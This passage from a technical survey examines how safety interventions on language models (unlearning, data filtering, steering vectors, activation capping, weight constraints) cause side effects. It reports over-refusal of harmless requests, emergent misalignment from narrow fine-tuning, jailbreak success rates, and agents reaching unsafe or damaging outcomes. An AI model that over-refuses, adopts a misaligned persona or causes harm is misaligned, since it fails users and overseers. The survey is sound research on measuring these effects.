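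This result seems to conflict with the experience of RMU's developers, who found that retain text close to the forget set undermined the forgetting. But the tasks differ in how much the two sets of text overlap. Facts about one novelist are easy to separate from facts about another, so training on one set need not restore the other. A textbook on viruses shares much more with a paper on making viruses more dangerous.

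### Dual-use knowledge

The harmful and legitimate uses of dual-use knowledge are hard to separate for technical as well as political reasons. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, gives three reasons why a change aimed at one use also affects the other. The two uses share a vocabulary, the early and middle layers of a network represent them similarly, and networks store more features than they have dimensions, so unrelated features share weights.

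Ronchetti's remedy is a null-space method like NSPO, but it records activations on harmless requests that each match a hazardous one, rather than on general questions. For example, a request to check that a software patch works is matched with a request to exploit the flaw the patch fixes. The method then allows only weight changes at right angles to the directions that account for 95% of the strength of the activations on the harmless requests. In the layers it edits, these directions take up 8% of the dimensions on average, which leaves most of them free for unlearning.

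The protection worked, but the removal was uneven. In one version, Qwen3.5-4B went from complying with 22.5% of the hazardous requests to 3.9% and kept 100% accuracy on the matching harmless ones. Gemma 3 4B also kept 100% accuracy, but its compliance with hazardous requests fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%. Another version, which edits the weights in a single step, lowered Gemma's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions only from 41.1% to 39.1%. The removal may have been weaker in Gemma because much of what it needs for the hazardous answers lies in the protected directions. If so, developers can't keep every neighbouring skill without also keeping some of the hazardous ones.

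Researchers also disagree on what counts as damage. Diamant and colleagues regard any large drop on safe questions as undesirable, but a defender of unlearning could reply that the method is supposed to work by removing knowledge around the hazard. *The WMDP Benchmark* avoids testing the most dangerous information directly, since publishing such questions would help attackers. It instead tests precursors, neighbours and components of that information, in the hope that a model without these will also lack the rest. Experts screened the questions and removed sensitive ones, so those that remain should be safe to publish. Whether a question is safe therefore doesn't determine whether a model should lose or keep the knowledge it tests.

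The benchmark's researchers had to decide such cases themselves. They included viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genes into cells. They acknowledged that this research is valuable for gene therapy, but judged that giving the general public access to it would do little good and might do harm. In chemistry, they wrote questions but did not try unlearning, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. They conceded that unlearning cybersecurity knowledge may hurt defenders as much as attackers, since both need to know how attacks work.

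One proposed solution is to serve the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. Approved users then keep the capabilities that a broad forget set removes, but a student or a small company without approval still gets the weaker model. A developer who publishes the original weights can't use this approach.

### Removing the data before training

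A developer can also leave hazardous material out of training, so that there is less to unlearn. Constantin (2026) describes a large-scale case from October 2026 in the Next Web article *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

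*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a commentary on Moonshot's announcement, reports that the company found hacking ability had grown as a by-product of broad training, through security content in the general data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks. In the test, the model gets a program, its source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing.

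The comparison uses the right reference model, a version of the new model with the same training apart from the cuts. This comes close to the retrained model in Ren and colleagues' definition, which unlearning researchers can rarely afford to train. The previous release, Kimi K3, solved only 33.3% of the tasks, so comparing the new model with K3 would show hacking ability more than doubling and hide the effect of the cuts. The comparison with the uncut version shows that the cuts cancelled about a sixth of the gain since K3. Maier calls this effect measurable but limited, and the new model's 81% is a high score for a model that anyone can download. The effect was probably limited because exploiting a flaw takes mostly general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

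Moonshot wanted to avoid extending what attackers could already do with the best closed models. It also argues that open models help defenders, for instance in checking old code that rarely gets a security review. By that reasoning, some of the lost 9.5 points also make the model less useful to defenders.

Both accounts compare the model with and without the cuts only on hacking. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. It evidently still codes well, but measuring the cuts' side effect on coding would require a Terminal-Bench score for the version trained without them.

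## How steering research measures side effects

Steering produces a different model at every strength, whereas an unlearning run produces just one. Researchers therefore usually measure the side effects of steering at a range of strengths, from zero to the point where the text becomes incoherent. To compare two steering methods fairly, they need to match them on some measure, such as the effect on the target behaviour or the KL divergence from the unsteered model.

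### Building a vector and setting its strength

Most steering vectors come from pairs of texts that differ in one respect. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, built a vector for harmlessness from harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a compliant answer. They ran the model on both versions, recorded a layer's activations *h* at the last token, and averaged the differences over *N* pairs:

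$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[h(\text{good}_i) - h(\text{bad}_i)\big]$$

To steer, the program replaces the layer's activations *h* with *h* + *kv*, where *k* is the steering strength.

Suppose a layer has only two activations. In one pair of texts, the good text gives (3, 1) and the bad text gives (1, 2). In another pair, the good text gives (4, 2) and the bad text gives (2, 1). The differences are (2, −1) and (2, 1), and their average is (2, 0). The differences in the second activation were accidental and in opposite directions, so they cancel. Steering at a strength of 0.5 adds (1, 0), which turns activations of (1, 3) into (2, 3).

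Averaging can't remove anything that always accompanies the target behaviour. For example, if the refusals in the pairs are always shorter than the compliant answers, the vector will also push the model towards short answers.

The strength controls both the effect and the damage because the later layers receive the full altered activations. Stickland and colleagues attribute the loss of performance to this, since a larger *k* moves the activations further from those the model was trained on. The effect also varies from prompt to prompt. Braun (2025) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that a vector that works on average may have no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. A developer who raises the strength to make the vector work on more prompts increases the damage on all of them. Braun found that vectors work more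 reliably when the differences within the pairs point in similar directions, which a developer can check before steering.

### Early measurements

Stickland and colleagues recount that early work checked for damage with a simplified version of MMLU and found some loss. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes a larger test on Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers steered with 29 features related to social bias and political views. These features are directions in the activations that a program had found without labelled pairs. The researchers varied the steering strength from −20 to 20. MMLU accuracy stayed roughly level between −5 and 5 for every feature. It fell sharply beyond that range, and the model sometimes became unusable at the extremes.

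Even within the safe range, steering can have side effects that MMLU doesn't detect. Steering with a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender-bias score by 10%, but it also raised its age-bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased the choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration itself. The researchers sampled only ten answers per question, so small differences are unreliable, but these are large enough to show that steering affected more than the intended topic.

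*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tested a feature more closely related to safety. Steering Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, towards refusal made it refuse more safe prompts and lowered its scores on benchmarks of factual recall and reasoning. The model didn't refuse any of the benchmark questions, so its scores fell because its answers were worse.

Later studies used a wider range of tests. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) used 17 datasets, covering bias, hallucination, social behaviour and other areas. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) found that steering towards a trait unrelated to safety can also weaken a model's refusals. MMLU scores may barely change when this happens, since the test's questions are not dangerous requests.

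### Training a model to tolerate steering

Stickland and colleagues tried to reduce the damage by training the model first. In their method, KL-then-steer, the model learns to give its usual output on ordinary questions even when a vector is disturbing its activations. The training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\text{KL}(p_v(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

where *p*<sub>v</sub> is the model in training with vector *v* added, *p*<sub>ref</sub> is the original model without it, and *x* is an ordinary question. The vector and its strength change at random from step to step, and some steps use no vector, so that the model also keeps its abilities when nobody is steering it.

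The researchers concede that this could in theory cancel the steering altogether, but the vectors still worked on attacks, meaning prompts written to get round refusals. This is probably because attacks look very different from the questions used in training.

The table gives results for Llama 2 7B Chat on a hard set of attacks and on MT-Bench, which is scored out of 10. It lists strengths without their sign.

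| Strength | Attacks succeeding, original model | MT-Bench, original model | Attacks succeeding, after KL training | MT-Bench, after KL training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 6.53 | 90% | 6.63 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 6.05 | 88% | 6.43 |
| 0.75 | 74% | 4.67 | 74% | 5.17 |

At a steering strength of 0.5, the training recovered most of the loss in conversation quality. At 0.75, it recovered only 0.5 of the 1.86 points lost, so quality still fell as steering got stronger. The safety gain was also modest. On an easier set of attacks, steering at 0.75 reduced the success rate from 20.3% to 17.6%. Fine-tuning on preferred and rejected answers, without any steering, reduced it to 14.3% and kept the MT-Bench score at 6.43. Stickland and colleagues therefore recommend steering as an addition to fine-tuning.

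The researchers also tried steering only when a classifier judged a prompt unsafe. One classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged every MT-Bench request safe, so steering could not affect that score. It flagged 70% of the prompts in the safety test, some of which were not clearly harmful. In a system like this, steering affects ordinary users mostly when the classifier wrongly flags their prompts.

*STR* (2026) trains a replacement for part of the steered layer, so that steering changes the target behaviour without affecting refusals. On three safety tests not used in training, it reduced the success rate of harmful requests to a steered Gemma 3 4B from 42.5% to 14.4%.

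### SteerScope

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared far more methods under the same conditions. It used SteerScope, a suite of 15 metrics, to test 23 methods on two models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Nineteen of the methods change activations. The other four are baselines: two kinds of prompt, LoRA, and full fine-tuning.

The task is to make the model bring a given concept into its answers. For each of 500 concepts, the researchers had another model write 72 pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without. GPT-4o-mini then scored steered answers from 0 to 2 for how clearly they expressed the concept.

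Eleven metrics measure side effects. GPT-4o-mini scores fluency and relevance to the question. Standard tests cover knowledge (MMLU), language understanding (SuperGLUE), mathematics (MATH), following precise instructions (IFEval) and popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Two scores measure social bias, and two more count harmful requests answered and harmless ones refused. Three other metrics measure transfer to other languages and dependence on the training data.

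To combine the side effects, Yang and colleagues express each loss as a fraction of the metric's scale and take the plain average:

$$C(k) = \frac{1}{11} \sum_{j=1}^{11} \frac{x_j(0) - x_j(k)}{s_j}$$

Here *x*<sub>j</sub>(*k*) is the score on metric *j* at strength *k*, and *s*<sub>j</sub> is the length of the metric's scale, made negative if lower scores are better. A fall in fluency from 1.9 to 1.7 counts as 0.1, and a fall in MMLU from 70% to 65% counts as 0.05.

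Any activation method that expressed the concepts more strongly than a prompt did also had a larger composite side effect. The prompt was a short instruction, written by another model and placed before the question. A-PSR, which learns a direction together with a rule for varying the strength from token to token, expressed the concepts more strongly than the prompt. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

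A composite score of 0.12 could mean a loss of 0.12 on every metric, or a loss of 0.66 on two metrics and none on the other nine. Gains also cancel losses. If a vector makes the model refuse more of everything, its better score on harmful requests offsets its worse score on harmless ones. The metrics often ranked the methods differently, and the ranking by needless refusals agreed least with the rest. A developer with a limit on needless refusals therefore has to check that score separately.

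### Damage in other languages

Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on English prompts, then tested it at that strength in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. These are some of the results for the 2B model on 50 concepts, with every score on the scale from 0 to 2:

| Method | Gain in concept expression, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
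| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

HyperSteer uses a second network to generate a vector from a description of the concept. The last row shows the simple vector from the start of this section, which reduced relevance almost as much as it increased concept expression, even in English.

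Of the 13 methods that worked well enough to compare, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages and 9 lost more fluency. The gain in concept expression mostly remained, so a developer who checked only that the steering still worked in Korean would have missed the damage.

At low strengths, some steering vectors slightly improved the 2B model's MMLU accuracy, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. If steering only disrupted the model generally, both directions would have lowered accuracy, so part of the side effect seems to come from links between specific concepts and abilities.

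### Weights, tasks and small models

Equal weights are arbitrary, since few developers care as much about a bias score as about harmful answers. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of this choice by drawing a million random sets of weights. In 99.8% of the draws for the 2B model and 99.9% for the 9B model, no other method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When the draws heavily favoured a few metrics, the figures fell to 88.6% and 92.1%. A developer who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore find a method better than prompting.

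Changing the composite's weights doesn't correct the scales. A model that guesses gets about 25% on MMLU, so one that starts at 70% can lose only about 45 points. If steering destroyed all the knowledge that MMLU tests and changed nothing else, the composite would rise by only 0.04, which is within a budget of 0.05.

The task may also favour prompting, because these models are heavily trained to follow instructions and are prompted to mention the concept even where it doesn't fit. The comparison can come out differently for safety behaviour. In Stickland and colleagues' tests, two system prompts with instructions to be cautious lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.53 to 3.54 and 4.44, because the model refused too many harmless requests. Those prompts stopped more of the easier attacks than steering did, but they lowered the score far more than moderate steering after KL training.

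Both models in SteerScope are small and belong to one family, and the methods that act on a single layer all used layer 20, which is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model and halfway through the larger. This is too little evidence to predict how a much larger model would respond. The judge is less of a concern because, in an earlier study with the same judging instructions, GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated with people's scores about as well as people's scores did with each other (0.58 and 0.57), though neither correlation is high.

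### Comparison at equal KL

Researchers can hold the side effect fixed and compare what each vector achieves, instead of plotting whole curves. Using the same steering strength everywhere does not hold the side effect fixed. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) scaled each steering vector to the length of the activations it was added to. Even so, Gemma 3 12B needed a tenth of the strength used for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B to keep its KL divergence similar, and at the full strength its divergence was about 100 times larger.

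Those numbers fit the rule, already met with perplexity, that KL grows with the square of a small strength. More exactly,

$$K \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, k^2\, v^{\mathsf T} F v$$

*F* is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's probabilities are to a push in each direction. Making the steering ten times stronger makes the KL about 100 times larger, but the effect on the target grows only in proportion to the strength. Suppose two tokens are equally likely and steering raises the logit of one by 0.1. Its probability rises by 2.5 percentage points, and the KL is 0.00125 nats. Raising the logit by 0.2 doubles the gain to 5 points and quadruples the KL to 0.005 nats.

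Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, combine the two relations. Write *g* for the gradient of the target score with respect to the activations. For a small budget *K*, the change in the score is

$$\Delta S \approx \sqrt{2K}\; \frac{v^{\mathsf T} g}{\sqrt{v^{\mathsf T} F v}}$$

Halving the budget therefore reduces the effect by only about 29%. The fraction measures how much a direction achieves for a given amount of disturbance. Suppose vector A raises the target score by 3 per unit of strength and has *v*<sup>T</sup>*Fv* = 4, while vector B raises it by 2 and has *v*<sup>T</sup>*Fv* = 1. A raises the score more at equal strength, but at a budget of 0.02 nats, A raises it by 0.3 and B by 0.4.

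Sadeghi and Becker set the budget on neutral text as follows:

1. Take 200 sentences from Wikipedia and record the model's probabilities for the token after each one.
2. Steer with the difference of averages at one modest strength, and compute the forward KL from the unsteered probabilities. Its average over the sentences becomes the budget, which came to between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats for truthfulness and sentiment.
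3. Try every other direction at several strengths, and record its KL on the neutral sentences and its effect on the target.
4. Estimate each direction's effect at exactly the budget by interpolating along the square root of the KL, since the effect is roughly proportional to it.

They used this to test the common shortcut of training a probe, a direction that detects whether a text has some property, and then steering with the same direction. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe changed the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the difference of averages at the same KL. If the KL had not been held equal, a researcher could have increased the probe's steering strength until the two effects matched, and might not have noticed the extra disturbance.

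Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge that equal KL on Wikipedia sentences doesn't guarantee equal damage elsewhere. The damage differed in their trivia experiment, where they steered the models towards answering "I don't know" with a budget set in the same way. Among the questions each model had been answering correctly, abstentions rose by 7 percentage points for Llama, 3 for Qwen and 1 for Gemma. The budget also covers only a single token, and small differences can add up over a long response.

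*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses the KL divergence as a penalty, choosing the steering that maximises reward minus a multiple of the divergence, as in RLHF. Because the divergence is counted over the whole response, part of the gradient comes from changes in which text the model writes. Estimating that part from samples is noisy, so the method replaces the KL divergence with an approximation that is easier to compute.

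### 960 directions at one budget

If any push of a given size changes the target behaviour somewhat, a good result for a steering vector may have little to do with the concept it is supposed to represent. To measure how much the concept matters, Luo and colleagues compared a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' mistakes with 960 other directions, all adjusted to a KL of 0.09 to 0.11 nats on neutral prompts over 16 tokens. A third of the directions were completely random, and another third were random mixtures of the eight main directions in which the model's activations vary. For the rest, they rebuilt the vector from its original pairs after randomly swapping the good and bad examples.

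On average, the completely random directions had 26.5% of the real vector's effect, even though they were unrelated to the target.

The effect also depended on the cosine between each direction and the real vector, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 at right angles and −1 for the opposite. Pooled over all 960, some of the averages were:

| Cosine with the real vector | Share of its effect |
|---|---|
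| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

Reversing the steering vector reverses its effect, so the vector does more than disturb the model. But a direction about 46 degrees away (a cosine of 0.69) still had 91% of the effect. This suggests that a developer could turn a vector away from directions that a valuable ability depends on and keep most of its effect. Luo and colleagues did not test this, and their table covers only one behaviour at one layer of one model.

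Steering seems to have made two models, Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, more inclined to contradict users, whether the users were right or wrong. A KL budget on neutral prompts would miss this side effect because users assert nothing in those prompts. The researchers asked each model questions on 64 facts, once with a user who stated the wrong answer and once with a user who stated the right one, and scored the answers in two ways. Steering improved the score against mistaken users in all four combinations of model and scoring method. In three of the four, it also lowered the score with correct users by more than the 0.10 that the researchers had allowed in advance.

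### Capping activations

Plain steering adds the same vector whether or not it is needed. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) introduces activation capping, which intervenes only when the activations leave a normal range.

The researchers had three open models answer questions as their usual assistant character and as many others, such as a hermit, an actor or a ghost. They subtracted the average activations of the role-playing answers from those of the ordinary ones to get a direction, the Assistant Axis, which measures how closely the model's behavior matches its usual character. Models drifted away from the assistant end of the axis in emotional conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In Qwen 3 32B, the further an answer was from that end, the more often the model gave a harmful response to the next question (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52).

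With *v* as the axis, scaled to length 1, capping replaces the activations *h* by

$$h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

The product *h*·*v* is the position along the axis, and the threshold *τ* is the lower limit on that position. If *τ* is 3 and the position is 5, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If the position is 1, the minimum is −2, so the program adds 2*v* to bring the position up to 3. The rest of the activations stay the same.

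The researchers compared four thresholds and many ranges of layers to find the best trade-off between reducing harmful behaviour and preserving capabilities. They chose the 25th percentile of the positions they had recorded, and applied the cap at 8 adjacent layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B. Capping a single layer had too little effect. A developer who tunes a cap this way needs to measure its side effects with tests that weren't used for tuning.

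The chosen threshold is close to the average position of ordinary assistant answers. Many harmless answers must therefore fall slightly below it and get a small push, so capping is gentler than constant steering but still affects ordinary use. The ability most at risk is probably writing in other voices, which MMLU doesn't test. Requests to write in a particular author's voice were among those that moved the models away from the assistant end, and a cap treats a novelist's request the same way as the start of a harmful drift. A behavioural invariance suite for this intervention should include fiction and role-play.

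## When a safety gain is only a loss of ability

A model that can no longer write a coherent paragraph also can't write a dangerous one, so it gets a nearly perfect score on a safety test that only counts harmful answers. The loss of ability is then the cause of the safety gain rather than a side effect of it.

One experiment even made a model look safer by pushing it harder towards bad behaviour. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, steered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a vector that makes it misaligned. At a steering strength of 0.3, another model judged 45.4% of its answers misaligned. At 0.5 the figure was only 5.4%, but by then just 4.7% of all answers were coherent, and 87.4% of those were misaligned. (The 5.4% is an average over questions, so it can exceed the share of coherent answers.)

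### The argument

A safety score can improve even though the model is as inclined to do harm as before, if three premises hold. First, writing a harmful answer takes ability, since the model has to understand the request, know the subject and put sentences together. Second, an intervention can damage those abilities. Third, a typical safety test counts a useless answer as a safe one. If the model later regains those abilities, for instance when somebody retrains it, the harm may return.

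*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), a study of AI agents that act in the physical world, supports the first premise. GPT-6 Astra reached an unsafe outcome in 72% of cases at low reasoning effort, 75% at medium and 94% at high. It never refused, so the lower rates at low and medium effort seem to reflect less ability rather than more caution.

Researchers have to check the second premise for each intervention. The third depends on the grader, since some graders make the opposite mistake and mark nonsense as harmful.

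### A random intervention of equal size

If a safety gain comes merely from disturbing the model, a random disturbance of the same size should also produce it. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) applied this control to steering that makes models decline to answer. Random vectors of the same length did not systematically change how often the model abstained, so the size of the disturbance could not explain the effect.

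"Equal size" can mean several things. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) compared steering vectors with random directions of the same length, directions built from the same examples with shuffled labels, and directions matched on KL divergence for unrelated prompts. The steering vectors did substantially better than all three. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, point out that an intervention spread over every layer is weaker at each one than the same total applied at a single layer. In one of their comparisons, matching the layer changed which method looked better.

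A single random direction is a weak control, because it may have an effect of its own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of story-writing, one random direction shifted the measured behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two of the strengths tested. Researchers therefore need to test many random directions to see how widely the effects vary.

Even comparing an intervention with many random disturbances of the same size can't establish whether its safety gain is only a loss of ability. The comparison shows whether any disturbance of that size would have worked, but the intervention may remove one particular ability that harmful answers require, which a random disturbance would almost never do.

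### Harmless tasks and competent answers

Researchers can detect the loss of a particular ability by testing it on a harmless task. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removed some of a model's weights to reduce harmful answers. It then scored separately whether the model could recognise a harmful request, explain why it was harmful, and answer trivia questions coherently. Some of the altered models refused almost anything that mentioned harm, even a request to explain it, so the researchers supplied the opening words of the answer to get past the refusal.

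In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested small models that developers had trained to resist malicious instructions hidden in documents and web pages. On 97 harmless tasks, four of these models failed to produce a valid first action 46% to 77% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the original models. They failed before reading any outside text, so they weren't reacting to an attack. An agent that can't issue a valid command can't carry out an attacker's command either, so its resistance to attacks would mean little. A fifth model, which Meta had trained with a similar method, failed only 5% of the time, so the damage was not inevitable.

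Another check is to count harmful answers only among the coherent ones. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 950 are coherent, and 190 of those are harmful. After an intervention, only 100 of 1,000 answers are coherent, and 20 of those are harmful. The harmful share of all answers has dropped from 19% to 2%, but the harmful share of coherent answers is still 20%. Researchers should also report how many answers were coherent, because the few that remain may come from easier prompts.

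The same method can show that a gain is real. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compared a model trained to refuse with one trained to give the most useful answer that is still safe. The second model was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious prompts also scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. A loss of ability is unlikely to explain the safety gain, since the second model was also more helpful.

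### Persona directions in emergent misalignment

Nadaf's main experiment passed the random control but left the question open. It studied emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour learned from narrow training spreads to unrelated questions. Nadaf looked in the original model's activations for directions that represent what sort of person is writing. The model read the same text twice, once after an instruction describing the writer as reckless and once after one describing the writer as careful. Since the text was identical, the difference in activations mainly reflected the description. The directions found for medicine, finance, sport and code overlapped over 600 times as much as random directions would. Together, such directions form what Nadaf calls a persona subspace.

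Nadaf then trained the model on reckless financial advice while removing this subspace from the activations at three layers:

$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^{\mathsf T}h$$

The columns of *Q* are the subspace's directions, at most four per layer. If a layer had two activations, (3, 5), and the subspace was the first coordinate, the projection would change them to (0, 5). Nadaf switched the projection off before testing, so the results show what the model had learned while the subspace was removed.

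A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as broadly misaligned if it was not about finance, scored below 30 for alignment, and scored at least 50 for coherence. Narrow adherence was the share of coherent answers about finance that scored below 50 for alignment, a measure of how well the model had learned the reckless advice.

| Training | Broadly misaligned | Narrow adherence |
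|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.7% | 0.902 |
| Persona subspace removed | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| Random subspace removed | 27.5% | 0.894 |

When Nadaf removed the persona subspace, average coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3, so the model still made sense. But narrow adherence, which measured how much the model still gave reckless financial advice, fell by 90 points, and Nadaf had required in advance that it stay within 5 points of its usual level. Nadaf tracked this unwanted behaviour to learn whether removing the subspace had only stopped bad behaviour from spreading, or had removed something more basic, such as the ability to represent a bad character at all.

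The fall to zero doesn't show which explanation is right, because both measures use the same alignment score. The projection raised that score by 59 points on average. If every answer scores 90, both measures are automatically zero. A model trained on good medical advice kept an adherence of 1.000 under the same projection, but that doesn't help, because adherence for that model meant scoring 50 or above. Asking the model to play a villain could have distinguished between the two explanations, but Nadaf did not run that test on this model.

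The random control is also weaker than it looks, because removing the random directions disturbed the model less than removing the persona directions. The number of directions was the same, but four random directions out of 5,120 carry less than 0.1% of the activations' squared length on average, and the model uses the persona directions much more heavily.

In a second experiment, Nadaf did test the ability to portray a bad character. This time the constraint applied to the weights. During training on reckless financial advice, the updates could not move along eight directions that the updates of three misaligned models had shared. Nadaf measured the results by comparing log-probabilities of prepared texts. For misalignment, the measure was the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned answer of similar length. For portraying a bad character, it was the log-probability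 of a capable in-character answer, such as a villain's speech, minus that of a refusal. The averages, in nats, were:

| Constraint on weight updates | Misalignment | Portraying a bad character |
|---|---|---|
| None | −34.61 | 9.31 |
| Shared directions | −35.15 | 3.50 |
| Random directions | −34.76 | 9.56 |

Misalignment fell by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.15 for random directions. The share of answers judged misaligned fell only slightly, from 22.6% to 20.9%. The character score fell by 5.81 nats, from 9.31 to 3.50. This means that the in-character text was typically about 11,000 times as probable as the refusal before the change and about 33 times as probable afterwards.

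The random control shows that both the benefit and the damage came from these particular directions, but not that one is possible without the other. Nadaf calls both results capability-confounded, meaning that the safety gain and the loss of ability occurred together and the experiment can't separate them. The two measures in the second experiment also overlap by design, since anything that makes text by bad characters less probable lowers both. A weaker constraint might have let the character score recover while preserving the reduction in misalignment, but Nadaf tried only the full-strength version.

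Other work suggests that a model can become safer while keeping most of its ability. KL terms reduced emergent misalignment but also hindered learning somewhat, as an earlier section described. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which discourages a model from strengthening a few internal features during training, reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without hurting performance on the task being taught, although the misalignment returned with longer training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that stopping training early usually avoided emergent misalignment and kept over 90% of task performance.

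### Safety at a stated level of capability

Researchers studying how fine-tuning affects safety often choose training settings arbitrarily. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that researchers should instead pick a task with checkable answers, choose the settings that give the best results on it, and compare safety at those settings. Otherwise a method can look safe because the model learned little.

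They trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets. They then asked 1,840 dangerous questions and had Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judge the answers. They compared ordinary LoRA with SafeLoRA, which adjusts the weight changes to stay closer to those that originally made the model safe. For SafeLoRA they report both the safest and the most accurate of the saved versions. Each cell gives accuracy on the task, then the share of answers judged harmful:

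| Model and task | LoRA | SafeLoRA, safest | SafeLoRA, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 68.5%, 6.9% | 49.7%, 2.5% | 67.8%, 3.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, school mathematics | 72.8%, 8.5% | 78.1%, 6.6% | 79.1%, 6.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, multiple-choice science | 86.9%, 48.7% | 84.8%, 4.5% | 85.9%, 5.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, science with reasoning | 77.7%, 5.7% | 67.8%, 6.6% | 75.9%, 9.7% |

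The first row shows why the comparison needs a stated level of capability. Llama scored 45.9% before training, so the safest version kept only 3.8 of the 22.5 points that ordinary training had added. The most accurate version was nearly as safe and kept almost all of those points. SafeLoRA improved both figures in the second row and worsened both in the last, so whether it helps depends on the model and the task.

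The 48.7% in the third row is also misleading, because models trained on multiple-choice questions began to answer every question that way, including dangerous ones. Llama Guard marked many of these single-letter answers unsafe, so a loss of ability looked like a loss of safety. Some of SafeLoRA's apparent benefit probably came from restoring normal sentences.

Task accuracy would not have revealed this problem, because the model answered 86.9% of the science questions correctly. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend always reporting the perplexity of the answers to the safety questions, which they measured with GPT-2. Many of the incoherent answers had high perplexity, but repetitive text can have low perplexity, so someone should also read a sample of the answers.

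Whether a model looked safer also depended on the test. After training on school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original model on one set of dangerous questions and less safe on another.

### When losing the ability is the aim

A developer may want a model to lose a dangerous skill, such as designing a pathogen. In that case, a "capability-confounded" result, where the model is safer only because it has lost an ability, is a success. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found that current safeguards on open models mostly suppress dangerous answers and leave the underlying ability in place.

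A safety gain that is only a loss of ability is justified when the developer named the skill as a target beforehand and the model loses only that skill. Incoherence is not justified this way, because nobody wants it. Removing dual-use knowledge is only partly justified, because legitimate users lose the skill too. A company that applied Nadaf's weight constraint could not claim to have reduced only misalignment, because its model would also be worse at portraying villains.

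The developer also has to measure the missing skill directly. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) describes how to argue that a model is safe because it lacks an ability needed for an attack. The developer must test each of these abilities separately and leave a margin for improvements after release, which can come from fine-tuning, added tools or software that helps the model plan. A missing ability offers no protection if a user can restore it by raising the reasoning effort, as with GPT-6 Astra.

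To check whether a loss would last, Nadaf edited the persona subspace out of a model's weights and measured how strongly the model then had to be steered to bring the misalignment back. If the edit had removed the tendency, this should have required stronger steering, but a strength of 0.15 was enough both before and after the edit.

Finally, a loss of ability can make a model more dangerous, because some harm comes from mistakes. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) tested AI agents on 20 tasks. The smallest model caused damage on seven of them, while the four most capable models caused damage on only one each. The models also differed in their training, so this is only a correlation, but a developer who weakens an agent to make it safer should check that it doesn't cause more accidental damage.
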